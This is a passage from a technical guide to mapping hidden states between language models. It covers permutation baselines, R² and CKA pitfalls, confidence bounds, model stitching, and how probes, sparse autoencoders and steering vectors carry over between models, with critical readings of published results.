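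**Shuffled pairs.** The researcher shuffles the target states among the fitting prompts, repeats the entire procedure, and scores the result on correctly paired test prompts. If the observed score exceeds those from all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. Every choice made with the real data has to be repeated for each shuffle, or the comparison favours the real score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which compares models by their best-matching layers, applies the same shuffle to every layer and then takes the maximum again. A second version shuffles only within each stratum, so its mapping can still learn differences between strata, such as code and prose. The gap between its score and the real one shows how much the real mapping captures about individual prompts.

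Random directions can also serve as a baseline for probes. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports that random directions reached AUROCs comparable to the trained probe's at most layers. After correction for the number of layers, the probe beat them only at the last layer, and only for two of the three methods of sampling random directions.

Neuroscientists estimate the best possible score, or ceiling, by recording the same response repeatedly. Rerunning a language model reproduces its hidden states almost exactly, so a ceiling estimated this way is close to 1 and not very useful. A more informative ceiling is the score from mapping a copy of the target model, trained from a different random start, onto the target. For transferred tools, the natural comparison is the same tool made in the target model. When Murphy and Brostow steered language models towards single words at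 middle depth, ridge-mapped vectors put the intended word first among 2,500 candidates 91.7% of the time. The target model's own vectors did so 98.2% of the time, so the loss from mapping was 6.5 percentage points, rather than the 8.3 points that a comparison with 100% would suggest.

Such figures aren't strict upper limits. At late layers, the model's own vectors scored 95.2%, while rotated vectors from other models scored 96.9 to 99.5%, depending on model size. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out a further weakness in matching a ceiling based on another network. Two networks can perform the same computation in forms that no linear function converts into each other. Each then fails to predict that part of the other, so the ceiling excludes something important as if it were noise.

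### Mapping between two prompts

A study of prompting from June 2026 put a whole family of mappings through several of these tests. It gave a model the same text with two different questions, for example what topic a story is about (prompt A) and what emotion it expresses (prompt B). The source was the hidden state at the last prompt token under A, and the target was the state at the same layer under B. The researchers compared five forms of mapping, each more flexible than the one before:

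| Form | Mapping |
| --- | --- |
| Translation | h + b |
| Rotation with one scale | cQh + b |
| Rotation with a scale for each axis | DQh + b |
| Affine | Wh + b, fitted by ridge regression with λ = 1 |
| Nonlinear | a network with one hidden layer of 512 units |

Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a number and D is a diagonal matrix. The study covered three language models and three models that also process images, with six datasets of 1,000 to 1,920 texts or images. It scored every form by five-fold cross-validation, using the identity as its baseline:

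R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖f(hᵢ) − tᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − tᵢ‖²

Translation accounted for the largest share of R², especially in early layers. The affine form added the next most, followed by rotation with one scale. Separate scales and nonlinearity added little. The more flexible forms generally contributed more with depth, and their contributions peaked in the final layers.

Translation moves every state by the same amount, so much of this R² does not measure how W treats differences between texts. If translation reaches an R² of 0.60 and the affine form reaches 0.80, the affine form removes half of the error that translation leaves, and this fraction is the better measure of W.

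The forms also differed when the researchers put mapped states back into the model. In seven published examples, they replaced the state from prompt A, which asked whether an image contains people, with an estimate of the state from a prompt asking how many it contains. The affine form led to the same count as the true target state for all seven images, and translation did so for four. When prompt A instead asked for the capital of France, the affine form matched the target for five of the seven images, while translation produced "two" for nearly every image.

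For the paraphrase test, the researchers reworded prompt B in three ways, fitted mappings to the states under each rewording, and scored them on the states under the original wording. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on stories, these mappings did almost as well as ones fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on images in different artistic styles, they did almost as well only in the deeper layers. This tests whether rewordings of a question lead to similar target states. The researchers didn't reword prompt A or the stories, so the test doesn't show whether a fixed mapping still works when its input is reworded.

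The mappings transferred less well to other datasets. Those fitted on the emotional stories lost the most when applied to short passages in six writing styles. The part of R² due to translation fell markedly in deeper layers, and the affine part made up for only some of the loss. Mappings fitted on the passages transferred better to the stories. One possible reason for the losses is that the average shift between two questions depends on the texts, since the representation of a story written to express fear should change more than that of a neutral passage when the question is about emotion. On the image datasets, translation also explained less of the variation after transfer, and more was left unexplained. The study tested transfer between datasets on only one language model and one vision model, with two datasets each.

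The cross-validated scores may also be somewhat high. The writing-style dataset contains 240 pieces of content, each written in all six styles. If the data were split by individual text, as the study describes, nearly every test passage would have the same content in another style in the fitting set. The affine mapping was also fitted on at most 1,920 texts, fewer than Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so ridge had to map many directions to zero that the simpler forms kept at full length. This could have hurt the affine mapping's performance, particularly on new datasets.

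### What pooled R² hides

As in the earlier example of length and truth, directions with high variance dominate R². With more directions, a mapping can fail on nearly all of them and still score well. Suppose one of 1,000 directions has variance 10,000 and each of the other 999 has variance 1. A mapping that predicts the first perfectly and returns the mean for the rest has

R² = 10,000 / (10,000 + 999) = 0.91

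although it fails on 999 directions out of 1,000. A mapping that gets those 999 right and misses the first scores 0.09.

Features that matter equally can also differ greatly in variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new examples. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A mapping that missed the hard feature entirely would therefore lose only about 0.05 in R². Lampinen and colleagues add that autoencoders trained to reconstruct a model's internal states with a squared-error loss also favour high-variance features, so interpretability methods built on them may neglect others that matter.

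One remedy is to score directions separately. For a unit vector u in the target space,

R²(u) = 1 − Σᵢ (uᵀ(Whᵢ + b − tᵢ))² / Σᵢ (uᵀ(tᵢ − t̄))²

R² along a single direction is the right score when the claim concerns that direction, such as the one a probe reads. To summarise the whole space, the researcher can first whiten the target states, which means rescaling them to have variance 1 along every principal direction. R² is then the unweighted average of the scores along those directions, which is 0.001 for the mapping that scored 0.91 before whitening. The researcher should compute the directions and scales from the fitting set and leave out directions with negligible variance, because whitening gives directions that contain only rounding noise the same weight as meaningful ones. Neither score shows which directions the target uses. To find that out, the researcher has to run the target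 on mapped states.

Pooling prompts causes a similar problem. Suppose the test set is half English and half French, with means of +3 and −3 along some direction and a variance of 1 within each language. A mapping that recognises only the language has an R² of 0.9 on the whole set and 0 within each half. The researcher should therefore score each group of prompts separately, relative to that group's own mean, and report the worst score as well as the average. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, an error detector for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.848 on all the new questions together, 0.911 on those about buildings and 0.724 on those about musicians. The worst score among many small groups will be low partly by chance, so each score also needs an uncertainty interval.

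### Centred kernel alignment

Many papers support a mapping with a similarity score that involves no mapping at all. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) popularised for neural networks. Its linear version, for centred states X and Y, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables, one per model, of the dot products between every pair of prompts. The result lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change if either model's states are rotated or all multiplied by the same number. The 2019 paper tested CKA on ten transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. It identified the corresponding part of another network in 74 to 96% of cases, depending on where the researchers recorded the states.

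With few prompts, CKA is close to 1 even for unrelated data. Each table's diagonal holds the dot product of every state with itself, and in high dimensions these entries are much larger than the others and always agree. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices, which one can rewrite as

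CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (n + 1)/p)(1 + (n + 1)/q))

For n prompts and the widths of the two Gemma models, 2,304 and 3,584, unrelated random states would score:

| Prompts | CKA |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 |

Real hidden states concentrate in fewer directions, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings, shuffling the recordings among the images barely changed CKA. A debiased version, which corrects for the diagonal entries and can be negative, fell to zero after the same shuffling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that shuffling or adding noise could raise the ordinary CKA score.

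A permutation test is the more general remedy. The researcher shuffles the prompts of one model many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts only the part of the original score above, say, the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that this agrees closely with debiased CKA and also works for measures that have no known correction. However, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the common debiased estimator can be far too low when an experiment records only some of the neurons, even if the two systems match perfectly. This should matter less for language models, since researchers can record every coordinate.

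Even a perfectly estimated CKA doesn't test a mapping, because calculating it doesn't produce a W that can be applied to a new prompt. CKA is also the same in both directions, while a mapping may work in only one. It can also be low when a perfect mapping exists. For example, let a and b be uncorrelated features with variance 1, and let the source state be (10a, b) and the target state be (a, 10b). Dividing the first source coordinate by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 gives the target state exactly, but CKA is 0.02.

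CKA can also be high when a mapping must fail. In the earlier example, the target has a length coordinate with variance 99 and a truth coordinate with variance 1. A source that represents only length has a CKA above 0.999 with that target. CKA effectively squares the variances, so it is even less sensitive to weak directions than R².

### How many test prompts

Some claims are about how often a mapping fails, not about its average error. The researcher then needs a yes-or-no definition of failure, such as a probe that gives different verdicts on the mapped state and the target's own state. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

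q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a mapping has no failures on 60 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.9%, so a mapping that fails on one prompt in 25 could still pass. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. With one failure, the bound for 60 prompts rises to 7.7%, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 473 prompts.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If 300 test prompts come from 20 templates, and the mapping tends to succeed or fail on a whole template at once, the test is closer to one with 20 prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 14%. The figures also assume that only one mapping was tested. A mapping with a true failure rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 prompts in a test. But if a researcher tries 20 such mappings, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 60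 is 61%.

The bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. Sixty prompts spread evenly over six strata give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate in each stratum, and lowering that bound to 1% in every stratum would take about 1,800 prompts. Prompts chosen to make the mapping fail can't be included in this calculation, because they aren't a random sample of the prompts the mapping will be used on. A single failure among them disproves a universal claim, but passing all of them doesn't bound the failure rate in use.

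## Testing whether the target model works on mapped states

A mapping can predict the target model's states well on new prompts and still produce states the target can't use, because the target's later layers may depend on directions that contribute little to R². Stitching tests for this by continuing the target's computation from the mapped states.

### Running the target on mapped states

To stitch layer l of the source to layer m of the target, a researcher takes the frozen mapping between those layers and, for each held-out prompt:

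1. runs the source up to layer l and records its state at every token position
2. applies the mapping to each of these states
3. runs the target on the same prompt up to layer m and replaces its state at every position with the mapped one
4. runs the target's remaining layers and its output head, the final step that turns states into next-token probabilities
5. compares the result with that of the unmodified target.

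Replacing the state at only the last position is a much weaker test, because later layers can still attend to the target's own states at earlier positions. A useful check of the code is to run the procedure once with the target's own states in place of the mapped ones. If the output differs from that of the unmodified target, the code has a bug.

The comparison should cover next-token loss, accuracy on whatever task matters, and the output distribution. Accuracy alone can hide large differences, since two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly may both be right on as few as 40%. The usual measure for distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

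KL = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the unmodified target gives to token v and q(v) is the probability after stitching. It is 0 only if the two distributions are the same.

Losses are easier to compare across models as a share of what the target could lose:

loss recovered = (L_floor − L_stitched) / (L_floor − L_target)

L_floor is the target's loss when every inserted state is the same uninformative vector, such as the mean target state. Chen and colleagues measured a loss for Gemma-2-9B of 2.36 on its own states and 3.28 on states mapped from Gemma-2-2B. If the floor were 10, the share recovered would be (10 − 3.28)/(10 − 2.36) = 0.88. If the floor were 7, it would be 0.80. The share therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the three losses.

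Even at 88%, the stitched model predicts text considerably worse than the unmodified target. Its loss is 0.92 higher, which means it gives the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the target does, on a geometric average. Even the small model on its own predicted text better than the stitched model did.

### Where the method comes from

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers to test whether two image networks capture the same visual information. They fitted these layers between networks trained on different data and found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with the later layers of AlexNet, an image classifier.

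In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) turned this into a general way of comparing networks. They froze both networks and trained only a linear layer between them, using the same matrix at every position in the image. They trained this layer on the task's labels, not on paired states, and defined the stitching penalty as the stitched network's loss minus the target's loss. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, the early layers of one could replace those of the other at any depth with at most 3% more errors. The early layers of networks trained without labels could replace those of a network trained with labels, with up to 5% more errors.

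Bansal and colleagues also found that early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. They concluded that successful networks learn similar representations, and that more data gives better versions of the same ones. Since the stitching layer was trained on the task, it could have produced the good results by itself. To check this, they stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained one, and the result performed much worse, especially when they stitched at later layers.

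### Reading one language model through another's output head

*Ventriloquist LLMs* fits affine mappings between the final hidden states of two models and passes the mapped states to a frozen linear component of the target model. In the first experiments, this component was a classifier trained on the target's text embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text), and the mapping was fitted on the training texts for the same task. Accuracy usually fell by 2 percentage points or less on six of the seven datasets, and the largest fall was from 97.0% to 91.2%.

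These results depended on fitting the mapping on texts from the task. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into topics, mappings fitted this way lost at most 0.3 points, while mappings fitted only on general text lost between 20 and 46. Classification is also an easy test, because a linear classifier with two classes depends on one direction of the target space, and the mapping can be wrong in every other direction without affecting the result.

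The losses seem larger on the seventh dataset, MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one pair, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 61.3%. But the paper reports three different figures for the native accuracy of classifiers on the same target embeddings (87.9%, 62.4% and 59.1%), so it is unclear how much of that fall the mapping caused.

The next experiments tested out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising texts unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Ventriloquist LLMs* uses the energy score

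E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the classifier's raw score for class k. A high energy means low confidence and suggests an unfamiliar text. On news and encyclopedia topics, mapped and native states gave AUROCs within 0.04 of each other. On a dataset of short questions (TREC), mapping raised the AUROC by up to 0.31 for some pairs and lowered it by up to 0.16 for others. The paper counts a higher AUROC as a success, but a rise from 0.738 to 0.916 means that the mapping changed the classifier's confidence, even if the change was useful. The native score for that target was also 0.954 in another row of the same table, so these comparisons are noisy.

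For text generation, the target component was the output head. The source model processed the prompt, an affine mapping converted its final state, and the target's output head chose the next token. The mappings came from ridge regression on 4,000 examples. The first test used 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with these accuracies in percent:

| Source | Output head from | Source alone | Target alone | Stitched |
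| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 42 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-270M | 58 | 22 | 49 |

The stitched scores track the source model's own scores. With Gemma's output head, Qwen still answered 68% of the questions correctly, although Gemma alone did worse than guessing. This is expected, because the source computes the state and the target only supplies the matrix that turns it into token probabilities. The paper reports that mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one works better than the reverse. Much of that difference comes from the source's own ability, although weak sources also tended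 to lose more of their accuracy.

Writing whole answers was harder. The paper tested 34 stitched pairs of models on 100 everyday instructions and had two language models score the answers from 1 to 10. The best pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7, while large models on their own scored about 6.5 to 7.1. Several small models scored around 4 on their own. Human ratings on a five-point scale gave the same order, with 3.0 for good stitched pairs and 4.5 for good single models.

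Quality seemed to depend heavily on the tokenizers. Among the 23 pairs of larger models, it correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position, and at 0.82 with vocabulary overlap. One likely reason is that the source has to read back every token that the target's output head produces. But quality also varied with the direction of the mapping, which doesn't affect either measure. Mistral-Nemo mapped to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13, and the reverse mapping scored 1.86. Every pair of a larger Gemma model and a model from another family had low overlap and failed, so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between families.

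Small sources failed even with identical tokenizers. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.83 through the output head of Llama-3-8B. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.00 alone but 1.18 through the same head, so poor writing ability doesn't fully explain its failure. Small models also have narrower states, which can fill only part of a wider target space, and this may explain some of the loss. *Ventriloquist LLMs* puts the minimum source size at about 4 billion parameters, but the small sources it lists have 1 billion or fewer, so the minimum could be lower.

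### Is compatibility confined to the last layers?

*Ventriloquist LLMs* then repeated the MMLU test at six depths for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was 0% in both directions for mappings between layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. One block before the end, it was 67% from Qwen to Llama and 0% from Llama to Qwen. At the end, it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. The paper concludes that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers and is a property of the output space, not a sign of shared reasoning.

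The 0% scores are weaker evidence against the mappings than they appear. The paper describes passing the mapped states directly to the target's output head and doesn't mention running them through the target's remaining layers. A mapping from the middle of Qwen to the middle of Llama could therefore be perfect and still score 0%, because Llama's output head doesn't normally receive middle-layer states. The test lacks a control that passes the target's own middle-layer states to its output head. Skipping the remaining layers might also explain the odd result one block before the end, if Qwen's last block changes its states much more than Llama's does.

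The paper's claim that the mappings fitted middle-layer states to machine precision does not establish that the target model works on mapped states either. With 1.55 million pairs and about 4,000 parameters for each target coordinate, such a fit would require an almost perfectly linear relation. The tiny residual more likely measures how accurately the software solved the regression equations.

The last-layer mappings work for some pairs, but whether the middle layers of these models are linearly compatible is still an open question. Murphy and Brostow successfully steered with vectors mapped at middle depth, which suggests that at least some directions transfer there.

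### A negative result in the middle of the network

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) ran the target's remaining layers on mapped states to test whether one language model could pass an intermediate state to another without writing text. The source, Pythia-160M, and the target, Pythia-410M, are from the same family and share a tokenizer. Zhang and Xin chose the layers in advance, at about two thirds of each model's depth. They scaled the target's states to unit length and fitted a linear mapping from the source's states to these scaled states. The mapping had an R² of 0.88 and an average cosine of 0.97 on the scaled states.

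The test had 396 questions that required combining several facts from a given context. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase. In the natural-language baseline, the small model wrote a text about the context, and the large model answered from that text and the question.

| What the target received | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| The prompt, with no change to its states | 8.84% |
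| Its own states, reinserted | 8.84% |
| Text from the small model | 8.33% |
| Its own states plus mapped states at strength 0.01 | 9.26% |
| A blend of both, with weight 0.30 | 4.88% |
| Mapped states only | 0.25% |
| Mapped states only, rescaled to native length | 0.76% |
| Mapped states from other questions | 0.59% |
| Random vectors of native length | 0.00% |

Adding mapped states changed accuracy by +0.4 points (95% interval −0.4 to +1.3), while replacing the target's own states with mapped ones reduced it by 8.6 points (7.0 to 10.2). Part of the problem was scale. The mapped states had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the target's own states, but rescaling recovered only half a point.

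The reinserted states show that the code worked, but correctly paired states did barely better than states from the wrong questions (about three correct answers in 396, against about two). Zhang and Xin suggest that the direction of the mapped states was still wrong. An average cosine of 0.97 leaves a considerable error, roughly 23% of the state's length, and here the error affected every position in the prompt.

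The additive result is much less informative. At a strength of 0.01, the added vector was at most about 1% as long as the target's own state, too short to expect much effect. There was also little to gain, because the target already had the full context and the small model's text didn't help it either. With only about 35 correct answers at baseline, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

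Zhang and Xin limit their claim to one pair of models, one direction, one kind of task, one depth and one linear mapping, and they did not train the target to use mapped states. They say a stronger target or an easier task could change the result. Within that scope, their study clearly shows that a mapping can fit well even when the target model can't work with the states it produces.

### When success comes from the mapping

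Success is hard to interpret when the mapping was trained on the task. In the clearest example, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the linear connection with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers, the stitched network was as accurate on these wrong labels as the original was on the right ones. The original network had never learned to call a 7 an 8, so the connection must have created that behaviour.

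Smith and colleagues got similar results with networks that had little in common. When they stitched a network trained on photographs into the last layer of one trained to recognise birdsong, the combined network sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy. The birdsong network was 78% accurate on its own task. They also found pairs of networks in which replacing either network's early layers with the other's improved its accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' view that such an improvement is a sign of a better representation, since two representations can't each be better than the other.

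Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of one image network could replace much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the connection produces states that differ from the target's usual ones but happen to lead to similar outputs. Direct measurements by Balogh and Jelasity later supported this.

Flexible mappings make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher applies an invertible function to a hidden state, replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those from another prompt, applies the inverse function, and runs the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, this counts as evidence that the replaced coordinates hold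 one of the algorithm's variables.

Sutter and colleagues prove that any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task, if the matching function can take any form. The other main conditions are that the network's states keep all the information in the input and that every output is reachable from every layer. The proof relies on the fact that an arbitrary function can compute whatever the algorithm needs from a state that identifies its prompt.

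Their experiments found such functions in practice. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm's only variable was the order of the names. With a nonlinear function trained on the model's output, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of test cases, although they couldn't do the task at all. Ordinary held-out sentences didn't reveal the problem, but the match was poor when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

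### Guarding against false positives

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, linear functions came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's accuracy fairly closely during training. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model, so this restriction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Smith and colleagues also used linear connections.

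Restricting the mapping to linear functions also assumes that models store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. Sutter and colleagues interpret the evidence differently and think some concepts are stored nonlinearly. Even if they are right, a linear mapping is the safer choice for a small fitting set, because a few dozen prompts can't determine a more flexible one.

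Fitting the mapping to paired states, without the task's labels, is probably the most effective safeguard. In the experiment with shifted labels, least squares on paired states would have returned the identity, and the network would have classified a 7 as a 7. Fitting this way doesn't reward the mapping for producing correct answers that the target wouldn't give on its own states. The mapping can still learn a coincidental correlation in the fitting set, like the one between topic and truth.

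A drawback of least squares is that it ignores which directions the later layers use. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching labels or outputs is too lenient and matching states at the stitched layer is too strict. It proposes training the mapping so that the target's later states, up to the last layer before the output, resemble those it produces normally. The paper also argues that Smith and colleagues got their results because ordinary stitching ignores which changes in the input leave each model's representation unchanged. A simple check would therefore be to change the digit in an image while keeping its colour and see whether the stitched network responds as the target does.

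Finally, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure with a randomly initialised copy of the source. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests this as a measure of how much the connection learns by itself. A random transformer's states still contain information about the input tokens, so the stitched model may score well above the floor even with a random source. Only the difference between the trained and random sources is evidence of what training produced. A large difference shows that token information and the connection's own learning don't fully explain the result. It doesn't show that the trained source uses the right cue, because a trained source that uses the wrong one would also beat a random source.

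### Why failure is ambiguous too

A stitch may fail because no linear mapping would work, or because the one tested is a poor choice. Smith and colleagues make this point about connections trained on the task, where training may stop before finding a good solution. Least squares always finds the linear mapping that minimises squared error, but Csiszárik and colleagues showed that a different linear mapping may work far better in the target model.

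The researcher may also have paired the wrong layers. If the source computes something at layer 10 that the target has by layer 15, a mapping from layer 8 to layer 15 has to supply information the source hasn't computed yet. The researcher can check for this by trying neighbouring layers on a validation set.

Mapped states are often too short, even when the targets weren't scaled to unit length. Least squares predictions vary less than the true states, so with an R² of 0.6 they have only 60% of the variance on the fitting set, and ridge shrinks them further. In most language models each layer normalises its input before processing it, which hides the problem at first. But each layer then adds an output of normal size to the state, and these additions soon outweigh a very short inserted state. Rescaling every position by the same factor may not fix this, because the first token's state is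 often much longer than the others.

If the two models use different tokenizers, a mapped state may be inserted at a position where the target model has processed a different part of the word. Even a good mapping then gives the target the wrong state for that position. Testing first on prompts that both tokenizers split identically shows how much of the failure comes from this mismatch.

Generation adds a further difficulty because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next. If a stitched model chooses the same token as the target 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 28% (0.99¹²⁸) of its 128-token answers will match the target's throughout. Not every difference is a mistake, but some lead to text that the source handles badly. In one example from *Ventriloquist LLMs*, an answer about dogs ended by repeating "highly specialized". This may partly explain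 why Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all its multiple-choice accuracy through Llama's output head, yet the same pair scored only 4.47 for written answers.

It is therefore better to measure next-token loss on fixed text, where every prediction starts from the same correct input, before testing generation. If the loss is close to the floor, the problem is in the mapping, the layers or the token positions. If the loss is close to the target's own and only the generated text is poor, small errors are probably accumulating.

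## Testing whether probes and steering vectors carry over

Stitching replaces the target's whole state, so errors in many directions can add up until the target fails. Transferring a probe or a steering vector is an easier test because the mapping has to get only one direction right, so success is weaker evidence that the mapping is accurate.

### How each tool passes through a mapping

A linear probe computes a score uᵀh + a from a hidden state h, with weights u and a constant a learned from labelled examples. A steering vector δ is usually the mean state for prompts that show a behaviour minus the mean state for prompts that don't. Adding αδ to a model's states pushes the model towards the behaviour, and α sets the strength of the push.

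A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds hidden states from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

z = σ(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + d

Each row of the encoder E detects one feature, much as a probe does. The function σ sets most of the resulting activations z to zero. Each column of the decoder D is the vector that one feature contributes to the rebuilt state ĥ, much like a steering vector.

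The mapping should take a steering vector δ to Wδ, since b cancels, but the formula in Bello and colleagues' paper adds b. If b were long compared with Wδ, every behaviour would get nearly the same steering vector in the target model. The paper doesn't report the length of b.

A probe made on the source has to score states of the target, so it needs a mapping in the opposite direction, t → W′t + b′. Substituting this into the probe gives

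uᵀ(W′t + b′) + a = (W′ᵀu)ᵀt + (uᵀb′ + a)

The probe's weights in the target are therefore W′ᵀu. The constant b′ matters here because it shifts the threshold between the probe's two classes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out that W′ has to be fitted separately, since W has no inverse when the two widths differ.

Mapping a probe with the rule for steering vectors can give a badly wrong direction. Suppose the target's first coordinate is ten times the source's, and the second coordinates are equal. The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (10, 1), while the probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The cosine between the two results is 0.20. The two rules agree if the mapping is a rotation.

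For a sparse autoencoder, Chen and colleagues map the target's state down to the source, apply the autoencoder there, and map the result back up. This is equivalent to a new autoencoder in the target, whose encoder is EW′ with constant Eb′ + e and whose decoder is WD with constant Wd + b. The new encoder and decoder have rank at most the source's width, however wide the target is.

Probe transfer by least squares has a simpler interpretation. With X and Y again holding the centred source and target states of the fitting set, the transferred weights are

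W′ᵀu = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀXu

Xu lists the source probe's centred scores on the fitting prompts, so this formula is an ordinary regression of those scores on the target's states. Transferring the probe is the same as scoring the fitting prompts with it and training a new probe on the target to reproduce the scores. If the transferred probe works, this shows that the target's states contain what the source probe detects, at least on prompts like these, but the rest of W′ could still be inaccurate.

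### Vectors the fitting set doesn't cover

The minimum-norm solution can be written as W = Yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X. Since Xδ = 0 for any unseen direction δ, W maps a steering vector along δ to zero in the target. With real data, rounding usually leaves a tiny non-zero vector instead, and scaling it to unit length turns numerical noise into a full-strength intervention.

Likewise, if the source probe gives every fitting prompt the same score, then Xu = 0 and the transferred probe's weights are all zero. For example, a probe for French becomes a constant if every fitting prompt is in English. More often, the fitting prompts vary along only part of a vector, and only that part carries over.

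### Mappings fitted on general text

Chen and colleagues fitted mappings in both directions between a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2). They trained the two mappings in each pair together, with a penalty when a state changed after being mapped to the other model and back. For Gemma-2, they used layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 33 of the 9B model. They used 180,000 web texts, each cut to 128 tokens, which gave up to 23 million pairs of states.

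Sparse autoencoders transferred only partly. The one trained on Gemma-2-2B left 21% of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42% in the 9B model. Unexplained variance rose from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the limit on rank. The transferred autoencoders were still useful as a starting point for training. Starting from one, an autoencoder for the larger Pythia model reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute.

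The probe tests covered eight classification datasets, with transfer from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. Transferred probes on whole hidden states were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Without retraining, probes that used only a few autoencoder features beat random features on most datasets but did poorly on code and on identifying languages. Retraining them on the larger model's states removed this shortfall, so the features had transferred but the old probe weights no longer suited them. General web text probably also covers code and foreign languages least.

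For steering, Chen and colleagues made vectors that switch a model's response from English to each of 20 other European languages. They used translated parliamentary proceedings, with 100 pairs per language according to the main text and 250 samples according to the appendix. The test was 163 prompts that didn't mention the other language. These are the percentages of responses in the intended language for some of the 20:

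| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 9 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 9 | 62 |
| Polish | 62 | 1 | 1 |

The German vectors transferred almost perfectly, while the Greek and Czech vectors hardly transferred at all, although the 9B model's own vectors worked for both languages. Languages that are more common in the web texts tended to transfer better. Uneven coverage in the fitting texts could explain this pattern, but so could a real difference between the models. Refitting the mapping with more Greek text would help to distinguish these explanations.

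In French and Portuguese, the 9B model's own (native) vectors rarely worked, and the mapped ones did much better. The 9B model can evidently be steered into French, so its native vector was a poor baseline. Chen and colleagues measure transfer as the mapped vector's success rate divided by the native one's, limited to between 0 and 1. By this measure, French counts as a perfect transfer, and so does Polish, where both vectors worked 1% of the time. Averaged over all 20 languages, the native vectors succeeded 32% of the time and the mapped ones 22%, but few individual languages are near either average.

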